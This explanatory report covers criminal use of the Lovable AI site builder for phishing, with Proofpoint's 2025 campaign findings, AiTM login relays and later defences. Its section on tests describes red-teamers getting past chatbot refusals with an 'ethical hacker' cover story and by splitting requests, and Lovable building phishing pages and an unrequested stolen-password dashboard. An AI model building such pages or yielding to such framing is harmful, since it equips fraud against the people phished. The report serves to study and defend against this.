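# Criminal use of the Lovable AI website builder for phishing: Proofpoint's 2025 findings

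## Lovable, phishing and the Proofpoint report

On 20 August 2025 the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were using Lovable to build and host fraudulent websites. Lovable is an AI app builder that turns a written description into a working website or application and hosts the result. Proofpoint's report, *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, describes Lovable pages used in stealing passwords, payment card details and cryptocurrency, and in delivering malware. Proofpoint said it had detected tens of thousands of Lovable links as threats in email each month since February 2025. It had also seen Lovable links in text messages, for investment scams and fake bank logins, but gave no count.

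Hipolito (2025), in *AI website builder Lovable fuels rise in phishing & scams*, credited the research to Tommy Madjar, Selena Larson and the Proofpoint Threat Research Team. They thought emails and scripts written by large language models had so far had little impact. They considered website builders different because these tools did work that used to require time and some knowledge of web development.

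Proofpoint sells email filtering and other security services to organisations. Its figures come from telemetry, the data it collects from the traffic it scans for customers, so its researchers see a great deal of what arrives in business inboxes and much less of what happens elsewhere. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2026, thirteen months after the report, Lovable announced that both companies were founding members of the Blueprint Alliance, alongside Google Cloud, Okta and several other technology firms. This tie is more relevant to what either company says about the other today than to the 2025 findings.

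Some press coverage understated the main figure. Proofpoint reported tens of thousands of links each month since February, but Wright (2025), in *Cybercriminals Abuse Vibe Coding Service to Create Malicious Sites*, left out "each month". Over half a year, the monthly figure adds up to several times as many links.

### Lovable and its features in August 2025

Lovable is a Stockholm company that launched its builder in late 2024. In July 2025, eight months after the launch, Lovable (2025) announced that investors including the venture capital firm Accel had put in $200 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion. The company said its purpose was to open software to the 99% of people who cannot code. Verna (2026), who was responsible for growth at the company, reported in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that in November 2026 users were starting 1.2 million new projects a week and apps built with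 Lovable were receiving more than 1 billion visits a month.

Many of the features that made Lovable convenient for small businesses also made it convenient for phishers. A free account came with five prompts a day, and Proofpoint noted that a single prompt can be long and detailed enough to produce a whole website. Proofpoint didn't mention that free accounts also had a monthly limit. According to Lovable's *Plans and Messaging limits*, as it stood in July 2025, free users got five credits a day, up to 30 a month, which they spent on messages to the builder. Someone who used all five every day would run out after six days. This limit probably mattered little for phishing if one prompt was enough to build a site.

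Lovable hosted finished sites for free at addresses ending in lovable.app, so criminals did not need to register a domain or rent a server, both of which cost money and can leave a trail. Free sites carried an "Edit with Lovable" badge, which an alert visitor might find odd on a site claiming to belong to a courier or bank. Paid plans, which started at $25 a month, let customers remove the badge, keep projects private and use custom domains for sites that Lovable still hosted.

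Free projects, by contrast, were open to other users. Anyone on Lovable could copy one and change it by prompt, a feature called remixing. A criminal could remix an honest company's site into an imitation of that company or another, or remix a phishing site that somebody else had already got working. Proofpoint found one such phishing template used in a parcel-delivery scam. A criminal could change its branding and where it sent the stolen data with a chat prompt.

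Lovable has since closed most of that route. According to Lovable's user guidance on project access, new projects on every plan became private to the user's workspace by default on 6 November 2025. On 22 April 2026 the company abolished public projects and converted the existing ones. Strangers can no longer copy a project by default, but an owner can still turn on public remixing for a particular project, which lets anyone with the link copy it.

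The change does not limit who can visit a finished site. Lovable has separate settings for access to a project and access to the published website, and a phishing page needs only the website to be open. The change may even hinder investigators, who could look inside a free project in 2025 but now find that harder.

Lovable's commercial terms have changed less. In November 2026 Lovable still gave free users five build credits a day and 30 a month, and reserved custom domains and badge removal for paying customers, according to its *Subscription plans*. By April 2026 it had also limited free accounts to five subdomains. The July 2025 plan did not include that limit, and it is unclear when Lovable introduced it.

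### How a phishing operation works

Phishing is fraud by impersonation. In credential phishing, the criminal tricks people into typing passwords or other login details into a false page. Other operations go after card numbers or cryptocurrency, or persuade the victim to install something. Most of them have the same parts, in roughly this order:

1. An email or text message gives the victim a reason to act, such as a shared file, a delayed parcel or a notice about employee benefits. The sender often uses a legitimate service to deliver it. Some of the messages that Proofpoint described came through SendGrid, a bulk email service, or Zoho Forms, a tool for online forms.
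2. The message carries a link, either in its text or inside an attached file.
3. The link frequently leads to an intermediate page. A redirector is a page whose job is to pass the visitor on to another page. A CAPTCHA gate does the same after a "prove you are human" puzzle, which also keeps out automated scanners.
4. The visitor arrives at the false page, which imitates a company login, a courier's payment form or a cryptocurrency platform. Where the aim is to spread malware, a download page takes its place.
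5. The criminal collects. A simple page sends whatever the victim types to a channel on the messaging service Telegram. More elaborate kits relay the login to the real service as it happens and steal the resulting session. A wallet drainer, which is a site or program that empties a cryptocurrency wallet, does its work once the victim connects the wallet.

Lovable could supply the intermediate page, the false page, or both. The distinction matters when judging how much AI helped the criminals, because a convincing copy of a courier's website with a working payment form used to take some skill to build, while a page with a sum to solve and an onward link took very little. In several of Proofpoint's cases, Lovable hosted only the intermediate page, and the false login page was hosted elsewhere. Since an intermediate page is so easy to build, much of Lovable's attraction in those cases may have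 been its web address.

Other hosts attracted criminals for the same reason. Trend Micro, another security company, counted 52 sites with fake CAPTCHA pages on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify. Vercel and Netlify are web-hosting platforms older than Lovable, and Trend Micro suggested that criminals might know them better. These counts are small, and they can't be compared with Proofpoint's monthly figures because Trend Micro counted sites and Proofpoint counted links.

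A lovable.app address helps a phishing link get past mail filters, which score links partly on their domain's record. A domain registered yesterday has no history and looks suspicious, but even a new free Lovable site shares lovable.app with many legitimate sites and benefits from their record. A filter's operator can block the whole domain, including the legitimate sites, or block malicious subdomains individually. Individual blocking happens only after somebody has recognised the page, and the criminal can replace it within minutes. A CAPTCHA gate makes detection harder still, because a scanner that follows the link finds a puzzle instead of a false login form.

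How serious this is depends on who runs the filter. A provider that handles mail for the general public can hardly block lovable.app, but a company whose staff never use Lovable can do so with almost no disruption. Proofpoint similarly advised that organisations should consider allow-listing, which means permitting frequently abused tools only where someone has approved them. A block on lovable.app would miss Lovable sites on custom domains, although a criminal who moves to one loses the benefit of lovable.app's good reputation. Proofpoint's monthly figure includes only links that the company detected as threats, so filters do catch many of these links.

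### Break-ins and leaks are separate matters

The criminals Proofpoint described used Lovable as customers do, by typing prompts and publishing the result. None of Proofpoint's findings involved a break-in at the company. The headline of TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack* suggests a break-in, but the article is about phishing sites that criminals made with Lovable.

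Lovable had its own security failure in 2026. In a statement reposted by CommunityOne, the company said that in February, while reorganising permissions, it had accidentally made the chats on public projects visible again. Researchers reported the problem through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting service, but reviewers there closed the reports because they thought the visibility was intended. Lovable denied that this was a data breach. The OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes it more severely, as unauthorised access to chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. On either account, the people at risk were Lovable's users, and the incident was unrelated to the 2025 phishing.

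Legitimate apps built with Lovable can also leak data by mistake. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lovable-Apps*, described a study by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that stored their data with the database service Supabase. They found 24,664 pages that sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and the records included email addresses in 7,403 cases. Some of those were public contact addresses or test data, so this is not a count of confirmed leaks. The sample is also not representative of Lovable apps in general, and Crissy Field sells security checks.

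The fault in those cases lay in the access rules of the generated apps, outside Lovable's own systems. Careless settings can have a similar effect on apps made with other builders. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access counted 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public by default. Articles often include such figures alongside figures about phishing, but these counts measure mistakes by honest users and cannot show how many criminals use Lovable.

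### Timeline, February to August 2025

- February: Proofpoint's monthly detections of Lovable links reach the tens of thousands, and its researchers identify a large campaign against Microsoft logins. Trend Micro, which had first seen fake CAPTCHA pages on AI-powered development platforms in January, records a sharp rise from February to April.
- April: Guardio, another security company, describes Lovable as a very easy platform for criminals to abuse.
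- 15 June: Proofpoint first sees the two Lovable pages that it lists from a campaign impersonating the courier UPS.
- 17 June: Proofpoint first sees two more of the Lovable pages that it lists as examples, one used in a further Microsoft impersonation and one imitating the cryptocurrency platform Aave.
- July: Lovable introduces checks on what users ask it to build and daily scans of published projects, by its own account and without a more exact date.
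- 17 July: Lovable announces its $200 million investment round.
- 22 July: Proofpoint first sees a Lovable page that offers a false German invoice and leads to malware. It dates the email campaign itself to the end of the month.
- 20 August: Proofpoint publishes its findings. Lovable announces further protections in the same week.

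## What Proofpoint saw in email

Proofpoint's main figure, tens of thousands of threats each month since February 2025, is a count of the Lovable URLs it detected in email. One site can have many URLs (full web addresses), for example when the sender adds a different code to the link for each recipient. Proofpoint did not define the count further, but it is probably of distinct URLs rather than messages, because a single campaign that February put Lovable links into hundreds of thousands of messages.

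There were probably far fewer sites than links. Lovable took down one phishing cluster of hundreds of domains in the week Proofpoint reported its findings to the company, and Trend Micro counted 43 fake CAPTCHA sites on Lovable. Neither number is a total, but both are far below the tens of thousands of links. There were fewer campaigns still, because one campaign can use many sites and links. Proofpoint's later post *Disruption targets Tycoon 2FA, popular AiTM PhaaS* defines a campaign as related activity within a limited period, which its analysts group by shared features such as senders, links and attachments. The campaigns in that post lasted between a day and a week, and ranged from a handful of messages to millions.

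The number of victims is unknown because Proofpoint's email data covers messages and the organisations that received them, but not how many people clicked or what they lost. Proofpoint also wrote that criminals were "increasingly" using Lovable but did not publish monthly figures, so readers can't check whether the number rose between February and August. It also did not give the number of harmless Lovable links in the same email data, which would show how much of the traffic was criminal.

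News summaries were imprecise about these units. Like Wright, Particle.news' *AI Site Builder Lovable Still Fuels Phishing and Malware Despite New Safeguards* left out "each month". It also overstated the email volume by attributing hundreds of thousands of emails to "some campaigns", when Proofpoint gave that figure for only one.

### The Tycoon campaigns

In February 2025, Proofpoint saw a campaign that sent emails about a shared file to more than 5,000 organisations. The link opened a Lovable page with a sum to solve. Solving it led to a fake Microsoft login page with the branding of the victim's employer. In June, Proofpoint saw a similar campaign that used emails about employee benefits, which appeared to come from the recipient's human resources department. Proofpoint did not report the size of the June campaign.

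The false login pages came from Tycoon, also known as Tycoon 2FA, a phishing-as-a-service operation that rents ready-made phishing tools and infrastructure to other criminals. According to Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026), subscribers paid a few hundred dollars a month and needed little technical skill. Okta sells login services to companies, and its customers were among Tycoon's targets.

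Tycoon already had its own CAPTCHA pages, so a Lovable CAPTCHA gate mainly gave these criminals an address with a better reputation. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* describes Tycoon's CAPTCHA pages in incidents from 2024 onwards, and Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) includes self-hosted CAPTCHAs among the kit's defences against detection. The criminals could also keep the Lovable page when they lost the page behind it. Okta noted this advantage in employee-benefits campaigns unconnected with Lovable, where the criminals could point the same redirector at a new phishing page after a takedown.

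### How a relayed login gets past multifactor authentication

Multifactor authentication (MFA) is a login that needs a second proof, such as a code, besides the password. It stops a thief who has only the password. Tycoon gets around it by relaying the login, a technique called adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) phishing. Proofpoint and Okta describe much the same sequence:

1. The victim arrives at the false login page, where the email address is usually already filled in.
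2. The victim types the password. Tycoon's server immediately passes it to the real Microsoft login.
3. Microsoft accepts the password and asks for the second proof. Tycoon relays that request to the victim.
4. The victim enters the code or approves the prompt on a phone, and Tycoon passes the answer on.
5. Microsoft completes the login and issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that lets a browser stay logged in without asking for the password again. Tycoon keeps a copy.
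6. The criminal loads the cookie into another browser and opens the account. Microsoft's servers treat this as a continuation of the login that the victim has just completed, so they ask for neither password nor code.

The criminal doesn't have to guess or break the second factor, because the victim supplies a valid one. Changing the code every thirty seconds doesn't help either, since the relay takes only moments. In Proofpoint's 2025 data, 59% of the accounts that criminals took over had MFA switched on. That figure includes takeovers by every method, not only those that used Tycoon.

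Passkeys and hardware security keys resist the relay because they tie the login to the genuine site. During setup, the device creates a secret key for that site's domain and never reveals it. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the secret key for the domain the browser is visiting. On a Tycoon page, the browser is at the criminal's domain, for which the device has no key, so the device produces nothing that Tycoon could pass to Microsoft. A person can overlook a wrong address and type in a code, but with these methods the software checks the domain and there is no code to type.

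Antiphishers, a site about phishing, also says that passkeys and security keys resist phishing because of this domain check. Okta recommends passkeys, smart cards and its own product, FastPass, and warns that AiTM phishing can capture codes from text messages and authenticator apps. Okta has an obvious interest in recommending FastPass, but the case for passkeys rests on how they work.

Security keys protect an account only as long as the employer requires them. If the account also accepts a text-message code as a fallback, a criminal can steer the victim towards that instead. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes a rented phishing kit that did this. Researchers who got into the kit's control panel found 4,148 stolen session cookies. Criminals' own records like these can show how many logins succeeded, but Proofpoint had nothing comparable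 for the Lovable campaigns.

### What became of Tycoon in 2026

Lovable was a small part of Tycoon's business. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) reports that the service reached more than 500,000 organisations a month, a hundred times the number in the February 2025 campaign, although Microsoft and Proofpoint see different traffic. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* estimates that there have been 96,000 distinct victims since 2023. There is no way to tell how many of them came through a Lovable link.

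On 4 March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and their partners announced that they had seized 330 of Tycoon's domains. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for the health sector, also sued the alleged creator. Proofpoint supplied data for the operation and a declaration for the lawsuit.

Security companies soon disagreed about whether the takedown had worked. CrowdStrike saw activity drop to a quarter of its usual level on 4 and 5 March, then return to normal. Okta detected 885 attempts in the month before the takedown, 1,470 in the rest of March and 631 in April. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) called the picture "nuanced and complex". Kelly's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out* reported Barracuda figures showing that attacks fell by 77% but still numbered more than two million a month.

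Most of the disagreement is about timing. The second-quarter edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that Tycoon messages fell only 15% in March, which is compatible with CrowdStrike's early finding of a quick recovery. But volume dropped 74% in May, and by June it was down to 1.2 million messages, compared with a monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025.

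Microsoft presents this as a 92% decline since the operation began, which gives the takedown somewhat too much credit. Volume had already fallen 54% in January, according to Microsoft's first-quarter figures, before partially recovering in February. The monthly percentages imply about 8.7 million messages in February, the last month before the takedown. Volume fell about 86% from that level by June, which is still a very large drop.

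Arrests followed in the summer, and the Singapore Police Force announced them on 3 August in *Foreign cybercrime syndicate arrested in Pakistan following international collaboration* (2026). According to TrendAI (2026), Pakistani investigators had arrested two people whom they accused of building and running phishing infrastructure under the Tycoon name, and four other suspects had left the country before the raids. No court had yet ruled on the accusations.

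Some Tycoon customers appear to have changed methods. Okta found strong similarities between earlier Tycoon campaigns and newer ones that used device-code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. The criminal starts a login and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code at the real Microsoft site, which gives the criminal's device access to the account. A passkey doesn't help much because the victim is at the genuine domain. EvilTokens sold a kit for this kind of phishing until Microsoft and Coinbase took its network down in September, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*.

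Phishers have also kept using CAPTCHA gates since Tycoon's decline. Microsoft counted nearly 12 million phishing attacks with these gates in March 2026 and 2.2 million in June, but the third-quarter edition of its *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the number then rose again.

### The UPS campaign

The courier scam of June 2025 was much smaller, at nearly 3,500 messages, but it relied far more on Lovable. The criminals sent the emails through Zoho Forms, with a link either in the text or in an attached file. The link led to a fake UPS site, either directly or through a redirector, and Lovable hosted both the site and the redirector.

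The fake site asked for personal information and card details, then for a code the victim had received by text message. Banks commonly send such codes to confirm online payments, so a criminal with both the card number and the code may be able to get a purchase approved. The codes expire quickly, but the Lovable app posted everything the victim entered to a Telegram channel, where the criminal could read it immediately.

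This method is simpler than Tycoon's. Proofpoint described only a form that collected what people typed and sent it on, with no relay to a real bank or courier. The form worked and needed no server beyond what Lovable provided. Proofpoint's researchers decided to investigate the builder's safeguards because they discovered that an app on Lovable was itself sending card data to Telegram. Until then, in June, the Lovable pages they had been seeing only redirected visitors to malicious sites elsewhere.

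The site came from a remixable Lovable project with the word "harvester" in its name. Someone could copy it for another scam without understanding how the form passed on the stolen data.

This makes it hard to judge the skill of whoever sent the emails. That person may have built the site through many prompts or used a finished one they found, and the messages would look the same to Proofpoint either way. The template made it easy for criminals to reuse each other's work, but Proofpoint did not report how many copies of the project existed before Lovable removed it, so it is unclear how often they did.

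### The Aave and German invoice campaigns

In June 2025, criminals used SendGrid to send nearly 10,000 emails impersonating Aave, a decentralised finance platform where people lend and borrow cryptocurrency without a bank. The emails linked to a fake Aave page on Lovable. That page redirected visitors to a second fake Aave site on a different domain, where they could connect a cryptocurrency wallet.

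Proofpoint thought the site was probably a wallet drainer, but did not report seeing it empty a wallet. The Lovable page was more than a gate in this case, since it had to look enough like Aave for visitors to continue to the other site, where the wallet connection took place. Proofpoint also said that many of the suspicious Lovable sites it found were related to cryptocurrency. Several imitated well-known cryptocurrency brands and appeared designed to steal card details instead of draining wallets.

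The malware campaign of late July used Lovable in a similar supporting role. Its emails were in German and impersonated a German software company. Their links or attachments led first to Cookie Reloaded, a redirect service that several criminal groups use to filter visitors and track downloads. Visitors were then sent to a Lovable page that posed as a secure site for downloading an invoice. The download button fetched an archive from the file-sharing service Dropbox. The archive contained a program named to look like an invoice. Opening the program started DOILoader, a malware loader, which ran zgRAT, a program that gives a criminal remote access to the computer.

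Proofpoint gave no volume for this campaign, but it later saw English-language campaigns that used the same techniques against different organisations. Whoever ran these campaigns had a redirect service, a loader and a remote-access program, none of which came from Lovable. Criminals can buy or rent such tools, so having them does not prove technical skill, but it does suggest that the operators were not beginners whom an AI website builder had just brought into cybercrime.

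### What Lovable supplied in each campaign

| Campaign (2025) | Messages | What Lovable supplied | Where the theft or infection happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycoon, shared file (February) | Hundreds of thousands | CAPTCHA gate | Tycoon's false Microsoft login, hosted elsewhere |
| Tycoon, employee benefits (June) | Not given | CAPTCHA gate | Tycoon's false Microsoft login, hosted elsewhere |
| UPS (June) | Nearly 3,500 | False UPS site and, for some links, a redirector | On Lovable, which sent the data to Telegram |
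| Aave (June) | Nearly 10,000 | False Aave page that redirected visitors | A second false Aave site, hosted elsewhere |
| German invoice (late July) | Not given | False download page | The victim's computer, after a download from Dropbox |

Bank impersonation mostly followed the Tycoon pattern. The page hosted on Lovable was usually a CAPTCHA gate that led to a fake bank login page on another site. In one example, the gate led to an MFA phishing kit that Proofpoint's researchers had not yet identified. Proofpoint gave no dates or volumes for the bank impersonation.

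Of the three campaigns with published volumes, the smallest relied most on Lovable. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Proofpoint chose them as examples rather than as a representative sample. Still, they are a reason not to use message volume to measure how much the AI builder helped.

A lovable.app address is also weak evidence of how a particular page was made. It identifies the host, and a model probably wrote most of the code, since Lovable builds sites from prompts. But the criminal may have remixed a page that someone else had prompted months earlier, or pasted in wording from a real company's site. Counts of Lovable links also miss AI-made pages hosted elsewhere. CrowdStrike found that Tycoon's operators typically used generative AI to make decoy pages, which they hosted on their own domains and showed to visitors from outside the places they were targeting.

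## Tests of Lovable's refusals and the defences it added

Two security companies tested Lovable in 2025, and both found that it would build a phishing site. Guardio, an Israeli company that sells browser protection to consumers, published the more detailed test in April, four months before Proofpoint's report.

### Guardio's benchmark of April 2025

Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) compared Lovable with two general chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers opened a free account on each and posed as a beginner with no coding skills who wanted to run a scam in which a text message leads to a fake Microsoft login page. The prompts followed a branching script, so a refusal from any of the three products led to the same follow-up attempts. In some of these the researchers claimed to be doing security work, and in others they replaced Microsoft with an invented brand.

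In the first stage, the researchers described the whole scam in a single, rather vague request. ChatGPT and Claude refused at first but complied when the researchers claimed to be ethical hackers, and each scored 25 points out of 50. Lovable immediately built the phishing page and put it online, scoring all 50. In the second stage, the researchers asked for improvements in five areas: a closer copy of Microsoft's page, ways to avoid detection, hosting, collection of the stolen passwords, and the wording of the text messages. Lovable produced an almost identical copy from a screenshot and, without being asked, added a dashboard for viewing stolen passwords. ChatGPT would not copy the page whatever reason the researchers gave, and offered at most a generic login form.

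Guardio gave each product more points the more it helped, up to a maximum of 380. It then converted the totals to a reversed scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant most resistant. ChatGPT scored 8.0, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. These scores correspond to about 76 of the 380 points for ChatGPT, about 217 for Claude and about 312 for Lovable.

These scores combine how willing a product was to help with how useful its help would have been to a criminal, so they are not refusal rates. In the hosting round, Lovable got 19 points out of 20 because it puts every customer's page online automatically, while Claude got 11 for explaining how to use other hosts. That round accounts for only 8 of the roughly 95 points separating them, although automatic hosting also contributed to Lovable's full marks in the first stage. ChatGPT's first login page had no working submit button, which made ChatGPT look safer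 on this scale.

In the first stage of Guardio's test, Lovable declined to store the stolen passwords or send text messages, and explained why. It then built the storage when the researchers asked for it separately. Guardio described Lovable's performance as "No guardrails, no hesitation", but the initial refusal was a guardrail, even though a separate request got around it.

The benchmark has other limits. Guardio's staff judged the quality of the answers themselves, and they gave Lovable "20+" out of 20 for the text messages. They tried only one scam on three products, which is too little to support a headline like SC Media's *Lovable AI most likely to be harnessed in phishing*. The scores are also out of date, because all three companies have since replaced the models involved. In September 2026, for instance, Lovable announced that its builder was using Claude Opus 5.5, which did not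 exist at the time of the test.

### Proofpoint's own attempts

Proofpoint's researchers tested Lovable after they found the UPS template sending card data to Telegram. With one or two prompts, they built working phishing sites, including the part that handles the stolen data. They also built a working ClickFix page, which persuades visitors to run a harmful command on their own computers. Lovable did not refuse or report an error, and it added deceptive wording to encourage visitors to interact with the page. Proofpoint says this investigation began around June 2025, shortly before Lovable introduced its new safeguards.

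Proofpoint's researchers also asked ChatGPT about a similar project. It replied that creating and deploying such a site would violate OpenAI's usage policies and probably the law in many countries. This was a single exchange, and Proofpoint did not say whether its researchers pressed further. Guardio's researchers had got past ChatGPT's first refusal with a cover story.

Proofpoint didn't publish its prompts or say how many attempts it made, so its test is less informative than Guardio's about how Lovable behaved under different conditions. But both companies found that in the first half of 2025, someone with no technical skill could ask Lovable for a phishing page in fairly plain terms and get one that worked. Both sell protection against phishing, but anyone with a free account could have checked their claim at the time.

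### Lovable's response, July to August 2025

Lovable told Proofpoint that it had introduced two safeguards in July. One checks prompts as users enter them and is meant to prevent malicious sites from being created. The other automatically scans published projects once a day.

When Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable matched some of them to a group of phishing sites that its trust and safety team had already discovered. Others were new to the company. Lovable removed one cluster of hundreds of domains within the week. Proofpoint's wording does not make clear whether this was the group Lovable already knew about. If it was, the sites stayed online for some time after Lovable's staff found them.

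On 18 August, two days before Proofpoint published, Lovable's head of security, Andriushchenko (2025), gave the first figures on its enforcement in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*. Andriushchenko wrote that an automated system checked content against more than a dozen of Lovable's policies and blocked about 1,000 projects a day, and that staff had taken down over 300 sites in the previous two weeks. Both figures cover all policy violations, and Andriushchenko did not say how many were phishing.

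The same post introduced Security Checker 2.0, which Wright listed among Lovable's new protections against fraud and abuse. The tool is designed to help honest customers avoid leaks. It looks for exposed passwords and faulty settings in a customer's own project and warns the customer, but a phisher can ignore the warnings.

According to SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise*, a summary of an article by the technology news site BleepingComputer, Guardio Labs tested Lovable again that summer and created a malicious site without any warning, despite the new protections. This one success shows that the safeguards had gaps, but not how large they were. The summary has no details on what kind of site Guardio built or whether a later scan removed it. Proofpoint expected the new policies to make phishing sites harder to build, but did not report repeating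 its own tests.

Lovable also promised further checks for that autumn, on user accounts instead of individual sites. These were meant to identify fraudulent activity and block malicious users before they did more harm. It is unclear whether Lovable introduced them.

### Guardio becomes a supplier

In October or the first half of November 2025, Lovable hired Guardio to scan every new site built on its platform. Mehta (2025), in *Security startup Guardio nabs $80M from ION Crossover Partners*, wrote on 19 November that Lovable had announced the partnership "earlier this month", while Calcalist's *Guardio raises $80 million as consumer cybersecurity demand surges* put the announcement in the previous month.

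Reports also differ on when the scan happens. SiliconANGLE's *Guardio lands $80M to expand AI-driven protection for everyday internet users* (2025) says it happens before launch. Andriushchenko, quoted in Guardio's announcement, said Guardio scans each site "as it's published". If Lovable holds a site back until the scan is finished, no victim can reach a page that fails, but if the site goes online first, Lovable has to remove it before the criminal's messages arrive. Guardio's product page says a verdict typically takes under 30 milliseconds, so the difference may be small for pages the scan recognises straight away.

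The announcement says the partnership prevented millions of harmful visits, but Guardio published no data to support this. The claim also depends on a guess, since nobody can count the visits a removed site would have received.

Guardio became a supplier to Lovable about six months after criticising it. Its chief executive, Amos Peled, told Calcalist that this was the company's first deal with a business customer and that 99% of its revenue still came from private individuals. The deal came too late to have influenced the April benchmark, although a poor score for Lovable did help to show why someone might need Guardio's product. Since the deal, Guardio has no longer been an outside tester and has had a reason to present Lovable's defences favourably.

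### What each defence can catch

Most of these defences can catch a copy of a bank's login page fairly easily. A page that only shows a CAPTCHA and then redirects the visitor is much harder to catch, because it need not imitate a brand or ask for a password, and honest sites also use CAPTCHAs and redirects. The table gives the likely strengths of each defence, judging by what it examines.

| Defence | What it examines | Copy of a bank's login page | Bare CAPTCHA redirector |
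|---|---|---|---|
| Check on prompts (July 2025) | The user's request | Likely to catch it, if the request names or shows the bank | Likely to miss it, because the request looks ordinary |
| Daily scan (July 2025) | The published project, up to a day later | Likely to catch it, perhaps after the emails have gone out | Likely to miss it unless the scan follows the link |
| Guardio's scan (autumn 2025) | Each new site, at about the time of publication | Likely to catch it sooner | Guardio claims to catch such pages but gives no results |
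| Account checks (promised for autumn 2025) | A user's behaviour across projects | May catch a repeat offender | May notice one user making many similar pages |
| Reports from outside | The page and the message that led to it | Catches it after the campaign has started | Catches it after the campaign has started |

The outside scanners that Trend Micro described get no further than the puzzle. Lovable hosts the project, so it can bypass the puzzle and read the code, which normally contains the address of the next page. It still has to judge whether that address is malicious, and the site may not have been reported yet.

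Guardio says its engine recognises "bridge pages" that conceal illicit activity, and harmless-looking pages that criminals use as one step in a fraud. This is the right problem to work on, since most of the campaigns Proofpoint described used Lovable for an intermediate page. But Guardio has not published how often the engine finds these pages or how often it flags legitimate redirects.

Account checks would be especially useful against redirectors. A single page with an arithmetic problem on it means little, but forty from the same user in a week would be hard to explain. Criminals can open new accounts, which is a nuisance but costs little when accounts are free. On its product page, Guardio offers to remove malicious accounts from AI platforms, but it doesn't say whether Lovable uses that service.

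Companies that filter email see the messages that lead people to a site, but Lovable doesn't. A puzzle page looks suspicious when it turns up in an email that claims to come from the recipient's human resources department. Lovable depends on others to pass that information on. Anyone can report a site by emailing Lovable the site's address and evidence, such as a screenshot or the name of the real site it imitates.

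Stricter automatic blocking would also disrupt honest users' work. Ynetnews' *Alice, Lovable partner to test AI coding systems for security flaws* reports that people created more than 25 million projects in Lovable's first year, an average of about 68,000 a day. At that rate, a check that wrongly stopped one project in a thousand would interrupt nearly 70 honest users every day.

### Why these figures give no success rate

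Lovable blocked 1,000 projects a day, or about 30,000 a month. In the same period, Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links a month. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of abuse that Lovable stopped, because one counts projects and the other counts links.

If Proofpoint's figure was exactly 30,000 links and every malicious site had 100 links, then only 300 sites got through, and Lovable stopped 99% of malicious sites. If every site had one link and each criminal Lovable blocked tried ten times before giving up, then Lovable stopped 3,000 sites and missed 30,000, a success rate of 9%. These assumptions are invented, but neither company has published anything that rules them out.

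Even if the two figures used the same units, they would cover different activity. Lovable's figure includes violations unrelated to phishing, while Proofpoint's covers only email to its customers. Calculating Lovable's success rate would require knowing how many malicious sites people tried to build and what share Lovable stopped before a victim visited.

The 300 sites that Lovable's staff removed in two weeks are also weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, because nobody knows how many malicious sites the staff missed. Some or all of the 300 may have been online before the safeguards started, and the figure may include the cluster that Lovable removed after hearing from Proofpoint.

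On a web page titled *Enterprise Grade Security for Everyone*, online by March 2026, Lovable says it prevents 10,000 malicious prompts a day and checks content against more than 20 policies. The 10,000 figure is not necessarily a tenfold improvement on the 1,000 projects of August 2025, because one project can involve many prompts. Lovable also had many more users by then, and might have blocked more prompts even with the same safeguards.

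### Evidence of abuse since the safeguards

Phishing through Lovable continued after July 2025. Trend Micro found that campaigns using fake CAPTCHA pages spiked again in August after a quieter early summer. It described the trend for Lovable, Vercel and Netlify together, so the trend can't show whether Lovable's share was falling.

In March 2026 a second outside company, the AI security firm Alice (formerly ActiveFence), described its work on Lovable's defences. Berger (2026) reported in *Building Boldly, Responsibly* that Alice had simulated abuse together with Lovable's trust and safety team. The tests covered ways of hiding a harmful purpose or introducing it gradually, and Lovable used the findings in its rules and policies. Alice, like Guardio, is a business partner of Lovable. It did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot use them to compare Lovable with its performance in 2025.

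Two months later the security firm Red Access found phishing sites built with Lovable that impersonated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. Lovable told Axios that it had started to review and remove them. By then Lovable had been using Guardio's scans for about six months. The daily scans were supposed to cover every published site, including any built before the scans began. Well-known brands should also be among the easiest for a scanner to recognise, so missing these sites is more worrying than missing a redirector would be.

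IRONSCALES, an email security company, described another case in an undated post that was online by August 2026. Criminals posing as the recipient's IT department sent an email asking the recipient to update their password and MFA settings by a deadline that week. The link led to a page on lovable.app that collected login details. The criminals sent the email through Amazon's email service from a domain they had registered a few weeks earlier, and it passed all the standard checks on a sender's identity. IRONSCALES said its product caught the email because the sender was unknown and the link had nothing to do with the targeted company's real IT systems.

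Red Access and IRONSCALES showed that phishing pages were still getting past Lovable's defences, but neither said how many such sites there were. Their findings are therefore consistent with even a large fall in abuse since 2025.

### Allow-listing and its cost

Lovable cannot catch everything, so organisations have to decide how to handle the links that reach them. Proofpoint suggested allow-listing, which permits only approved sites. This works even against a page that only shows a CAPTCHA and then redirects the visitor, because the filtering doesn't depend on identifying the page's purpose.

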